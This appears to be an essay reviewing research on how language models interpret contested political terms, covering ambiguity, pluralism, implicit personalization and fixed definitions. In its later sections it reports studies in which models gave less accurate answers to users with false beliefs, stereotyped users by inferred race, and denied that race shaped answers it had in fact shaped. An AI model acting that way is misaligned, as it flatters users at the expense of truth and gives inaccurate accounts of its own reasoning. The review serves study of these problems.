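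The dilemma is probably less severe than it sounds. Americans already defined socialism in different ways in 1949, so a model that followed each user's sense would mostly preserve an existing confusion. Users can also read other things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a taxonomy with examples but don't measure whether chatbots have changed how the public uses any word. But the case for setting out the competing senses doesn't depend on a large effect on public vocabulary, because a user who loses the alternatives is already worse off.

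### How narrow models' answers are

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), *What and Whose Knowledge?*, for the claim that models give only a few generic descriptions of concepts such as "democracy" and "free speech". The study supports this claim only weakly. Wright and colleagues prompted 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 templates such as "write me an essay about" the topic. They used a model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, then grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the ones they found. A model that made four claims equally often would score 4, and one that nearly always made the same claim would score close to 1.

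The study uses democracy and free speech as two of its four illustrations. For each, the most common claims were broad, and the fifth most common appeared about half as often as the first. But the study counted claims about democracy, not definitions of it, and a model could make thousands of different claims while using a single definition.

The current version of the study also reports fairly encouraging results. Diversity rose over three years in most families of models. The most diverse model, GPT-5, had an average diversity score of 2,621 per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search. Wright and colleagues found that larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and that giving models web pages to draw on made them more diverse. These scores pool the responses to 200 prompts, but a person who asks about Denmark normally reads only one response.

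More recent work supports the worry about narrowing. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested leading models in two domains and found that they often reduced a large range of valid answers to a small standard set. But *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett) argues that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from the way developers turn a raw model into an assistant. The assistant gives longer responses, each combining information that the raw model would have spread over several. Contested terms call for variety within a single response, so a model that gives everyone the same answer could still do well if that answer covers the main senses.

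There is stronger evidence that models differ in how they apply contested words. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 principles from an earlier version of the constitution Anthropic uses to guide the training of its model Claude, and rewrote them as rules. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models gave split verdicts in more than half of the conversations. The share was over 85% for a rule about recognizing universal equality and for another about desiring only "humanity's benefit".

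Five coin tosses would fail to all match about 94% of the time, so on these two rules the panel was not far from chance. However, a single dissenting model was enough to break the consensus, and many of the conversations were ordinary ones that presumably had nothing to do with equality. Models could disagree about whether responses to spreadsheet questions "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" without having different conceptions of equality.

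In another test, which gets closer to interpretation, He et al. told each model to read the rules narrowly and then broadly, and picked out the conversations where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts. They then checked which verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, but most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. So each model had default readings that nobody had specified, and these defaults varied from rule to rule.

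He and colleagues want to reduce this disagreement, either by rewriting the rules or by telling models how to interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats the disagreement as noise, when it may reflect several reasonable moral positions. They think agreement could be worse, because it would make one reading look like the only correct one. He and colleagues seem to have the better case when a developer has to enforce a rule, since people need to know what it requires. But the user who asked about Denmark isn't enforcing a rule, so the model can give them both readings.

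### Answering once for each interpretation

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to recognize questions with several interpretations, and reward them for listing the options or asking which one the user means, so that a single confident answer doesn't always score highest. They also suggest that a chat interface could show interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each, and let the user switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". Image generators, which have to fill in details such as a person's age or race, could offer labelled choices.

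Institutions that use models to classify things could also change how they use them. One existing idea for content moderation is to have a model judge a post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy, because their wording may need work. Another is to give the model examples of past decisions and have it decide which one the new case most resembles, much as a common-law judge would.

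Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't test these design ideas. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, built and tested something close to the first. Their model lists the possible interpretations of a request and gives an answer for each. In one example, a passage names the states that ruled Silesia: Greater Moravia in the ninth century, Bohemia in the tenth, then the early Polish state, and the Holy Roman Empire in the fourteenth. After a question about Bohemia, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The model replies that the answer is Greater Moravia if the user means the state before Bohemia, Poland if they mean the one after, and the Holy Roman Empire if they mean the fourteenth-century ruler.

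Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

- For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, which is the number of correct answers the model found divided by the number that exist. Finding two of the three rulers of Silesia earns 2/3.
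- For a clear question, the reward is precision, which is the number of correct answers the model gave divided by the total number it gave. One correct answer and one unnecessary extra earn 1/2.

The training data needs to include all the acceptable answers to each question but not the interpretations, because the model generates those itself. Human judges checked 60 ambiguous questions and found that about nine in ten of the model's interpretations fitted the answers it paired with them.

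The researchers trained and tested the model on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage, and Ambrosia contains requests that the model had to turn into database queries. The researchers also tested the Ambrosia-trained version on AmbiQT, a third dataset with more complicated databases. The table gives results for ambiguous questions. Coverage is the percentage of questions for which the model found every correct answer, and precision is the percentage of its answers that were correct. The untrained models received written instructions to look for several interpretations.

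| Dataset | Model | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Small, instructions only | 45.5 | 42.7 |
| Abg-CoQA | Large, instructions only | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Abg-CoQA | Small, trained | 61.0 | 53.5 |
| Ambrosia | Small, instructions only | 3.8 | 30.8 |
| Ambrosia | Large, instructions only | 18.3 | 48.9 |
| Ambrosia | Small, trained | 74.1 | 77.5 |
| AmbiQT | Small, instructions only | 9.3 | 27.2 |
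| AmbiQT | Large, instructions only | 38.2 | 63.2 |
| AmbiQT | Small, trained | 49.1 | 58.2 |

The large model has almost 60 times as many parameters as the small one, and the table uses whichever of the large model's two versions had better coverage. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from March 2026, covered only 16% of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions with the same instructions. Being more capable in general doesn't seem to make a model much better at listing interpretations.

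Asking the same model again doesn't help much either. When Saparina and Lapata took ten separate answers from the untrained small model, without telling it to look for ambiguity, coverage rose from 11% to 19% on Abg-CoQA and stayed at zero on Ambrosia. The model kept giving the same interpretation. This is better evidence of ambiguity collapse than the counts of claims about democracy, although the questions are much more mundane.

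The trained model's main fault is that it finds ambiguity where there is none. On clear questions in Abg-CoQA, only 41% of its answers were correct, the same as before training. This is partly because the reward did not penalize extra answers to ambiguous questions. The training mix also matters, since Saparina and Lapata had repeated the ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. Without this repetition, precision on ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA rose to 81%, but coverage fell to 16%. A model trained on ordinary conversations, where most questions are clear, would probably seldom mention a second interpretation.

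Saparina and Lapata also compared listing interpretations with asking a clarifying question. With simulated users, asking led to full coverage of 55% of ambiguous questions on Abg-CoQA and 63% on Ambrosia, compared with 61% and 74% for listing. They hadn't trained the model to ask questions, so the comparison favours listing. They limited the list to five interpretations and suggest that clarifying questions may work better when a question has more than five.

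None of the three datasets tests political terms. Their ambiguities concern, for example, which person "he" refers to, or whether a budget limit applies only to thrillers or also to horror films. The passage or database limits the possible interpretations and the researchers know the correct answers, whereas no passage limits what "socialist" can mean. Still, the method trains a model on questions that people have answered differently, so developers could collect answers about Denmark from people in different communities and train on those. They would have to check that the answers differed because people understood the word differently, not because some were wrong about Denmark.

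### Overton pluralism

Researchers who study opinions rather than word meanings have a similar ideal. In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) borrow the term in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* to mean the set of all reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer or combines them all.

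Covering opinions is different from covering senses. "Should the United States copy Denmark?" calls for a range of opinions, and the model may be unable to say which is right. "Is Denmark socialist?" calls for a range of senses, and once the user picks one, the facts largely settle the answer. A response can also cover every opinion but use only one sense, for example by giving arguments for and against socialism while assuming that socialism means state ownership.

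In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) devised a way to score responses against this ideal. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and asked each person three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and work. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well responses from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A response covered a group's view if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, and the response's score was the share of groups it covered.

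Participants fell into six groups on the gun control question. A response might represent only the people who want stricter laws, about 61% of participants, and a group with a mixed position, about 5%. It would score 0.33 if every group counts equally, because it covers two of the six views, and about 0.66 if each group counts in proportion to its size. The first method gives a rare view as much weight as a common one, while under the second a model can ignore small groups and lose little of its score.

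The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. Counting a view as covered if any of the models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted groups by size, seven of the eight models scored lower than a hypothetical model that represented only the largest group on each question. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

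But a feeling of being represented may be the wrong thing to measure. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* also includes an automated version of the test, in which a model predicts people's ratings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this scoring often ranks a one-sided response above one that presents several perspectives. It proposes checking instead whether the response contains at least one perspective that matches the user's. That would suit contested terms better, because someone who uses "socialist" only for state ownership may dislike an answer that also mentions the welfare state, even if it states their own sense accurately.

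People may see a response that covers more views as less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with ratings of political slant from another study and found that models with broader coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison included only seven models, so this result could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing which senses to include

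Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of acceptable answers can lead to false balance, where a fringe position looks as respectable as a common one. The danger is smaller for word meanings, since telling a user that some people use a word in a certain way doesn't endorse that use. But it can still make the use look more respectable. For example, a one-party government may call itself democratic because it claims to act for the people. If a model lists this as one sense of "democracy" alongside free elections, without saying who uses it, the model makes the government's claim to be democratic more credible.

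Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. It would be hard to give precise figures for "socialist", because poll results depend heavily on how the pollster asks. Models also seem to be poor judges of popularity. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measured how well models cover the views in Reddit discussions and found that they were bad at ranking those views by popularity. The models also covered fewer views after a user revealed their own. A model should therefore probably stick to rough descriptions, such as "many Americans use the word this way", and base them on surveys where it can.

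Someone also has to choose which senses to list. Users can't tell that a sense is missing if they have never heard of it, so an incomplete list looks complete to them and may mislead them more than a single answer would. *POW* (2025), a study of the political positions that models will express, found that the range varied between developers and that models rarely expressed strongly authoritarian or right-wing liberal positions. If the same gaps affect word meanings, models may leave out the senses used by people who hold those positions. Listing the senses makes the developer's power over meaning easier to notice and criticize, but doesn't remove it.

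A sense belongs in the answer if a fair number of people use it and the question could plausibly be about it. Popularity alone isn't enough. In Gallup's 2018 survey, about as many Americans connected socialism with being sociable as equated it with communism, but someone who asks whether Denmark is socialist doesn't need to hear about sociability. Senses that lead to the same answer can share a sentence. For Denmark, state ownership, central planning and one-party rule all lead to "no", so the model can mention one or two of them. It couldn't combine them when answering about China, which has one-party rule but also a great deal of private industry.

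An answer to the Denmark question in this style might be: "It depends on what you mean by 'socialist'. If you mean that the state owns or plans most of the economy, Denmark isn't socialist, and its prime minister rejected the description on those grounds in 2015. Many Americans use the word for a country with high taxes and a large welfare state. Denmark fits that well, although there is no agreed threshold for how large the welfare state must be. If you meant something else, I can answer for that meaning."

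The answer says who uses each sense and calls neither the real one. It also mentions that the welfare-state sense has an unclear boundary, which a plain "yes" would hide. The last sentence lets the user add a sense the model left out.

### When a word is better left open

Sometimes people benefit from not settling what a word means. Gur-Arieh et al. give the example of the slogan "we are the 99%", which brought together people who were angry about debt, housing, wages and political influence. A more exact slogan would have lost some of them. Diplomats deliberately leave clauses open to interpretation so that states with different interests can sign the same agreement. He et al. note that legislators do something similar, since a vague statute is easier to pass when each side can hope its own reading will prevail. A model that fixes the meaning of such a term can break up a coalition by revealing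 that its members meant different things by it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this point against models that choose one meaning, but setting out all the senses can have the same effect. Suppose two parties ask a model to tidy up a joint statement that commits them to "equality". If the model replies that the word could mean equal treatment, equal opportunity or equal outcomes, and asks which they mean, it may restart an argument they had chosen to avoid. It would do better to correct the grammar and leave the word unchanged.

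The open wording that helped the parties agree also makes it hard for voters to know what the parties will do. If a voter asks what the statement commits the parties to, the honest answer is that "equality" could mean several things and they didn't specify which.

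## The case for inferring the sense from context

People work out the meaning of most words without noticing that there was a choice. Someone at a British petrol station who hears "I left my coat in the boot" knows that the coat is in the back of a car. A chatbot that asked about every such word, or listed its senses, would be tiresome and would understand people less well than an ordinary listener does. The conversation often shows which sense the user means, and a model that ignores this makes users repeat themselves.

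"Liberal" illustrates this better than "socialist" because its sense depends so heavily on the country. In the United States it usually means left of centre, and liberals there tend to want the government to do more. In Australia and much of Europe it tends to mean favouring free markets. The Liberal Party is Australia's main centre-right party, and Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the prime minister who denied that Denmark was socialist, led a party that calls itself liberal in roughly this sense. So the answer to "Do liberals favour tax cuts?" is mostly no in the United States and mostly yes in Australia. If a user has been asking about the Australian budget and the model replies about the Democratic Party, it has missed the context the user already gave. An answer covering both senses would be correct, but half of it would be about a country the user hadn't asked about.

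### How cues change the odds

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether liberals favour tax cuts. 7,000 use "liberals" to mean people left of centre, and 3,000 use it to mean supporters of free markets. The British spelling "favour" appears in 10% of the first group's messages and 60% of the second's. Of those who use that spelling, 10% of the first group and 50% of the second have also mentioned an Australian city. Of those who have done both, 60% of the first group and 2% of the second asked about the US Congress earlier in the conversation.

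| What the model has seen | Left of centre | Free-market | Chance of the free-market sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, ignoring its spelling | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| British spelling | 700 | 1,800 | 72% |
| British spelling and an Australian city | 70 | 900 | 93% |
| Both, and an earlier question about Congress | 42 | 18 | 30% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds of the free-market sense start at 3 to 7, and each cue multiplies them by how many times as often it appears with that sense as with the other. British spelling is six times as common with the free-market sense, so the odds become 18 to 7. The city multiplies them by five, and the question about Congress divides them by 30, which brings them back to 3 to 7. The percentages for the city apply only to people who use British spelling. Australians normally do, so treating the two cues as independent would count some of the same evidence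 twice.

With the invented scores from the "socialist" example, guessing is better than covering both senses only when the model is more than 90% sure. Here the model should not guess from the spelling alone. It should guess once it has seen the city, and stop guessing when it sees the question about Congress. Spelling is a weak cue in practice too, because Canadians also write "favour" and Canada's Liberal Party is closer to the American sense.

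### Words belong to communities

Listeners use a speaker's background in much the same way. In *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, Cai, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) studied words like "bonnet", which usually means a car part in Britain and a hat in the United States. They played 22 such words to 57 British and 63 American listeners, each of whom heard only one accent, and asked for the first thing that came to mind. When the speaker had an American accent, 58% of the responses that fitted one of the two meanings fitted the American one, compared with 48% when she had a British accent.

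Only the British listeners clearly adjusted to the speaker's accent. 63% of them encountered American English every day, while only 8% of the Americans encountered British English that often, so the Americans may not have known which meaning British speakers prefer. Listeners' own dialect also mattered far more than the speaker's accent. The Americans gave the American meaning 78% of the time, and the Britons gave it 28% of the time. People are good at using context, but they mostly interpret a single word according to their own habits.

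In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues blended British and American accents until a word did not clearly sound like either. British listeners interpreted these neutral words according to the accent of the words around them. The researchers conclude that listeners work out where a speaker comes from and then use this to interpret everything the speaker says. AI models that take speech as input seem to do this less. According to *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), they made little use of what a voice suggested about the speaker's age or gender, though they adapted readily when the prompt stated the gender.

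The British listeners knew what the psychologist Herbert H. Clark, in a 1998 chapter, called a communal lexicon, the word meanings that members of a community take for granted with each other. Doctors have one and so do Australians, and an Australian doctor can use either, depending on the listener. To understand "liberal", a listener must work out which community's lexicon the speaker is using.

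The two parties also need a reason to assume they share a lexicon. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, gives the example of a father and son on a beach with a conch shell between them. The shell is common ground because each is aware of it and knows the other is too. An Australian city that the user has mentioned is a bit like the shell, since the user knows the model has read about it and can expect the model to use it. The "u" in "favour" is different because the user probably didn't type it to tell the model anything.

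*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to training data, arguing that every language model models particular varieties of language, even if its developers never chose them. A variety is a population of texts, written or spoken, that people of a certain background produced in a certain kind of situation over a certain period. Background, situation and period can each change what "liberal" means. Australians and Americans use it differently, political theorists may apply it to both main American parties, and a British newspaper from 1880 would use it for the party of free trade.

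Grieve and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on American English, which would be more likely to misread "boot" and "underground". The same presumably applies to "liberal". They call the mismatch between a model's training text and the varieties it should represent "varietal misalignment", and they recommend choosing training text that covers the dialects and registers of the people the model serves. They argue from theory and hypothetical models and don't train a model to test the idea. But if they are right, a model that doesn't try to infer the user's variety defaults to whichever variety supplied most of its text, so it isn't neutral. Training on more varieties gives the model the knowledge to interpret an Australian correctly, but it still has to recognize that the user is Australian.

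### Why wording is an uncertain guide

People also change how they speak to suit their listeners. The sociolinguist Allan Bell called this audience design, and based the idea partly on New Zealand newsreaders who worked for two radio stations and pronounced words differently on each. Users may do the same with a chatbot. An Australian who thinks of ChatGPT as an American product might write "favor", or use "liberal" in the American sense to avoid confusion. The wording that the model interprets would then partly reflect what the user assumes about the model.

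A feature of speech can also suggest several things about a person. Penelope Eckert argued in 2008 that each such feature has an indexical field, a set of related social meanings, rather than one fixed meaning. A particular use can bring out any of them. For example, an American who pronounces the "t" in "water" crisply may sound educated, British, prim or annoyed. British spelling in a message might similarly come from an Australian, a Canadian, an Indian civil servant or an American who has lived in London. It is much weaker evidence of what the writer means by "liberal" than of what they mean by "boot".

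Some speakers deliberately use dogwhistles, which have a second sense that only insiders recognize. In 2003 George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary praise, while many evangelical Christians recognized a line from a hymn. In other cases the hidden sense changes what the sentence is about, as when a politician says "inner city" and some listeners understand "Black neighbourhoods". The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready argue that listeners work out the hidden sense from the kind of person the speaker presents themselves as.

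Dogwhistles are the clearest case where asking the user would fail, because the speaker wants to be able to deny the second sense. The model can only detect that sense by inferring it from context. But most people who ask how to improve inner-city schools mean schools in the middle of a city, and a model that assumed a coded meaning would insult them.

### Implicit personalization

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) starts from the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests that the user is American, so the model should answer brown. If the user writes "colour", it should answer black and white. The paper uses the term "implicit personalization" for inferring a user's background from how they phrase a request and adapting the answer to it. A model that didn't personalize would mention both kinds of ball.

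To test whether a model does this, Jin and colleagues draw a causal graph. The user's text affects two things inside the model, its reading of what the question means and its guess about the user's background, and both can affect the answer. The ideal experiment would change the guess about the background and nothing else. But nobody knows exactly where a large model stores that guess, so they change it indirectly:

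1. Write a question in the style of one background.
2. Rewrite it in the style of another, keeping the meaning the same.
3. Give the model both versions and compare the answers.
4. Repeat this with many questions and test whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

This "indirect intervention" works only if the second step, the rewriting, preserves the question's meaning. Otherwise, a difference between the answers doesn't show that the model reacted to the user's background. Preserving the meaning is harder with contested terms than in the football example, because the word that marks the user's community can also be the word whose meaning is in question.

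In the first of three case studies, Jin and colleagues asked seven models 1,650 questions in American and British versions, which differed in spelling and vocabulary (for example, "metro" and "tube"). The answers to the two versions had an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means identical, and the difference was statistically significant for every model. This shows that the models' answers varied with the wording, but it doesn't show that British users got the right answers for Britain.

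In the second, models wrote essays in response to 518 prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners, and an automatic scorer graded the essays. Personalization would be harmful here, since students shouldn't get worse help because of their dialect. Jin and colleagues report a disparity only for Alpaca, an early open model, but six of the seven models had at least one difference between dialects that passed the paper's own significance threshold. These differences went in both directions, so they don't show a consistent bias against either group.

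In the third study, users stated a belief, such as that the earth is flat or that it is round, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. Seven of eight models answered correctly less often, by 3 to 9 percentage points, when the user's stated belief was false. Such users may be pleased with the answer, but it leaves them worse informed. A model that infers what a user means by "liberal" should use the word in that sense without changing the facts it reports.

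Jin and colleagues suggest three tests of whether implicit personalization is acceptable. The consequentialist test is whether the adapted answer does more good than the ordinary one, counting long-term effects and effects on other people. The deontological test is whether using the user's background breaks a law or regulation, for example on privacy or discrimination. The contractualist test is whether people would accept the practice after public discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented.

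If a user has mentioned Melbourne, interpreting "liberal" in the Australian sense easily passes the first test, provided the guess is right. It probably passes the second, since the guess relies only on a place name from the conversation. It fails the third if the response doesn't mention the guess, because the user can't consent to something they don't know about.

### Inferring the person and matching the community

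Later work suggests that models are good at working out who they are talking to. In *IP-Dialog*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models conversation histories that hinted at attributes such as the user's age, profession or place of residence, then asked questions whose answers depended on those attributes. The two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did better than human annotators. Both date from 2024, and current models are much more capable.

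The results may overstate the models' ability. GPT-4o wrote both the conversations and the correct answers. It made each exchange reveal one attribute, whereas real users reveal themselves less neatly. For some questions, the model had to predict what exercise a user would enjoy or whether they would go to a basketball game, so a high score partly reflects agreement with GPT-4o's assumptions about what people of a certain age or income like.

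Peng and colleagues also tried different ways of prompting the models to reason. The best was to decide which kinds of attribute mattered to the question, infer those attributes, and then answer. Even the strongest models did worse when they simply answered. This approach suits contested terms such as "liberal", where a model should decide that the user's country matters and then look for signs of it. It has no reason to guess the user's age, sex or income.

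Knowing a user's community doesn't help a model much unless it also knows how that community talks. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 models could answer as members of 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as parents and people who have chosen not to have children. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from each community's posts, and the best model chose the expected answer about 65% of the time.

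Most models did better when the prompt included 12 examples of how the community had responded on the same topic. Just naming the community usually helped less, though it worked best for the two Claude models. Models did well on diet and religion, where communities have clear positions, and worse on music and technology. On abortion, scores ranged from 28% for a small model to 81% for a larger one.

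Chen and colleagues compare the 65% with 81% for people, but the human figure seems to come from a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which isn't a percentage of correct answers, so the gap is hard to interpret. The benchmark also measures whether a model can express a community's views, which is more than handling a contested term requires. A model can use "liberal" as Australians do without arguing for free markets. If developers train a model to imitate a whole community, it may learn the community's views along with its vocabulary, and those views may slant its answers. It would be safer to give the model examples of how the community uses the word.

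### Where inference goes wrong

The cues that help a model interpret a word can also lead it to stereotype the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations in which users mentioned foods, hobbies and other things that people associate with certain groups. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect what the model had inferred about the user. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma model indicated an Asian user 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. Even when users stated their gender at the start, if their interests were stereotypical of a different gender, the probe for Meta's Llama model indicated that gender up to 38.6% of the time.

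Cues about a user's identity don't all have the same effect. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found that cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the film recommendations of all five models tested, while cues suggesting a white user changed none. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that even different cues to the same identity produce different results, so a test that uses one kind of cue may be a poor guide to how models behave in real conversations.

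Telling a model to ignore demographics isn't a reliable fix, since Yan and colleagues found that it sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing the internal signal for a cue worked as well as the instruction or better, but only for some models and attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues could push a model's internal representation of the user towards an identity the user had stated, but pushing it towards "no information" made the model mention the stereotyped group more often.

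Inferring the sense of a word is easier to justify than guessing which films someone likes, because the user meant something by the word and the model has to interpret it. The danger is that the model will rely on broad assumptions about the user when a place name would have been enough to settle the meaning.

Inferring a user's background also raises a privacy problem. Yan and colleagues note that leading models can recover personal attributes from ordinary text. Jin and colleagues ask whether the inferred background disappears after the conversation or stays on file where others might see it. A record that a user means "free-market" by "liberal", combined with similar records for "woke", "socialist" and "equality", could add up to a guess about how the person votes, even if each record seems harmless by itself. A model can avoid most of this problem by using only the current conversation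 and keeping no record of its guesses, but it would then have to infer the user's meanings again in each conversation.

A model can guess a user's background correctly and still choose the wrong sense of a word if the user is quoting or borrowing somebody else's language. A student in Melbourne might paste in an American column and ask, "Why does the writer think liberals will raise taxes?" The student's background suggests the free-market sense, but the columnist is using the American one. Similarly, a user who writes "so-called woke companies" may be borrowing a critic's sense of "woke" to attack that usage. The British listeners in Cai and colleagues' experiment applied one judgement about the speaker to every word, which works well unless the speaker is quoting someone. A model should work out the sense for each use of a word and give more weight to the surrounding text than to the user's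 profile.

The user may never find out that the model guessed. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's answers vary with the politics it infers, and notes that users may not know that a model is profiling them or changing its answers. The long-term effects of guessing are also unclear. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalized models affect people over time, but it told the models not to speculate about participants beyond the information supplied.

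Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer doesn't help much. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 requests for university and neighbourhood recommendations to seven models. References to things that people associate with a racial group shifted the recommendations towards places with more members of that group, while dialect alone had little effect. When users had only hinted at their race, the models acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that race had played a part, the neighbourhoods it had suggested to Black users were 17% Black on average, compared with 12.5% for users who had given no sign of their race.

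### Stating the assumed sense

A model can answer many of these objections by stating, in half a sentence, which sense it has assumed. It might tell the user in Melbourne, "If you mean 'liberal' in the Australian, free-market sense, then yes, liberals generally favour tax cuts."

A half-sentence defining the word helps most with errors that the user would otherwise not see. A user who meant American liberals, for example, can spot the mistake. Models' poor record of admitting to racial influence matters less here, because the half-sentence defines the word for the rest of the answer rather than reporting on the model's inner workings, and the user can check whether the answer fits the definition. The half-sentence also reduces the risk that two people get different answers without realizing they asked different questions.

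Stating the guessed sense works only if the user reads the statement. Suppose the model is 72% sure, the added half-sentence lowers the answer's value by 0.05, and a user who notices a wrong guess ends up with an answer worth 0.5. If every user notices, guessing and stating the sense is worth 0.81, about the same as the 0.8 for covering both senses. If only half notice, it is worth 0.60. If the model is 93% sure, stating the sense is worth about 0.86 even when half of users miss it, the same as guessing silently. These numbers are as invented as the others, but they suggest that stating the sense works best when the model is fairly sure. When it isn't, it should give both answers.

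Quotation is also fairly easy to handle this way. If the model says it is taking "liberal" in the Australian sense, the student can reply that the columnist is American. The model would do even better to name the source of the word, as in "the writer seems to mean liberals in the American sense".

Stereotyping is a harder problem, because the half-sentence reveals only which sense the model chose. A model that guesses the user is a middle-aged Australian businessman might state the right sense of "liberal" and still choose its examples, tone and level of detail to suit a businessman. It could also disclose the guess, but "since you seem to be Australian" may annoy people even when it is true. Naming the sense without describing the user avoids that annoyance but hides how the model chose the sense.

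The half-sentence does almost nothing to protect privacy. Users learn from it that the model has made an inference, and they may object, but only after the fact. Only limits on what the model infers and what the company stores can help protect their privacy.

A model that stated every assumption would be as tiresome as one that asked about every word. It can leave an assumption unstated when all the likely senses lead to the same answer, or when the user has already made the sense clear. For example, a model asked when Australia's Liberals last won an election doesn't need to explain which sense of "liberal" it is using.

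## The case for one stated definition and neutral wording

A model that infers what each user means by "socialist" will tell one person that Denmark is socialist and another that it isn't. Both answers may be right, but anyone who compares them will probably conclude that the chatbot tells people what they want to hear. The fourth approach avoids this by using the word the same way for everyone. The model takes a definition from a law, a body of scholarship or a dictionary, states it, and otherwise uses neutral wording. Asked about Denmark, it might reply, "Denmark isn't socialist by the definition I use, which is state or collective ownership of industry. Most Danish companies are private."

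Official unemployment statistics use one stated definition. By the international standard, people are unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Many people think the count should also include those who have given up looking. But because statisticians publish the definition and apply it every month, readers can tell whether unemployment has risen, and critics know exactly what they are objecting to.

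A chatbot with a fixed definition would treat users equally. It wouldn't need to know anything about them, which removes the privacy and stereotyping risks that come with inference. It would also be easy to check, because a tester could ask about Denmark in fifty different styles and count any change of definition as a fault. If the chatbot infers which definition each user means, the tester has to work out whether each change was a mistake or a correct reading of the user.

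OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument about viewpoints. Under the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model may adjust its tone on a hint from the user, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. These defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and requiring an instruction keeps any change visible. The most reasonable version of the fourth approach applies the same rule to words. The model uses "socialist" in the ownership sense until the user says they mean a large welfare state, and then switches to that meaning.

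But a fixed definition often won't match the user's. In the 2018 polls, 17% to 43% of Americans defined socialism as government control. Suppose that 43% of users mean government control and that the invented scores from the earlier examples apply. Stating one definition and answering by it then scores 0.67 if every user notices the definition and 0.24 if half do, compared with 0.8 for covering both senses. A fixed definition of "socialist" is therefore worse at giving people the answer they were looking for, so the case for it has to rest on equal treatment and predictability.

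A single stated definition works better for words that have legal consequences. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their country who has a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Many people use the word for anyone who has fled a war or a flood. A person who asks a chatbot whether they are a refugee may be about to apply for asylum, and the everyday sense could mislead them badly. But the right definition still depends on which law applies, since a 1969 African convention also covers people who flee foreign occupation or serious public disorder.

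### What developers have published

The objectivity section of the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". The rule didn't list any such terms, so the model had to recognize them. In one example, a user asks what jirgas are and whether Afghans still use them. The approved answer describes a traditional council of elders, explains why communities value it, and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer calls it a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace.

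A model can report loaded words without adopting them by attributing them to the side that uses them. In another example, the model is asked whether it believes in affirmative action and replies that supporters see it as a way "to level the playing field", while critics consider it a form of discrimination.

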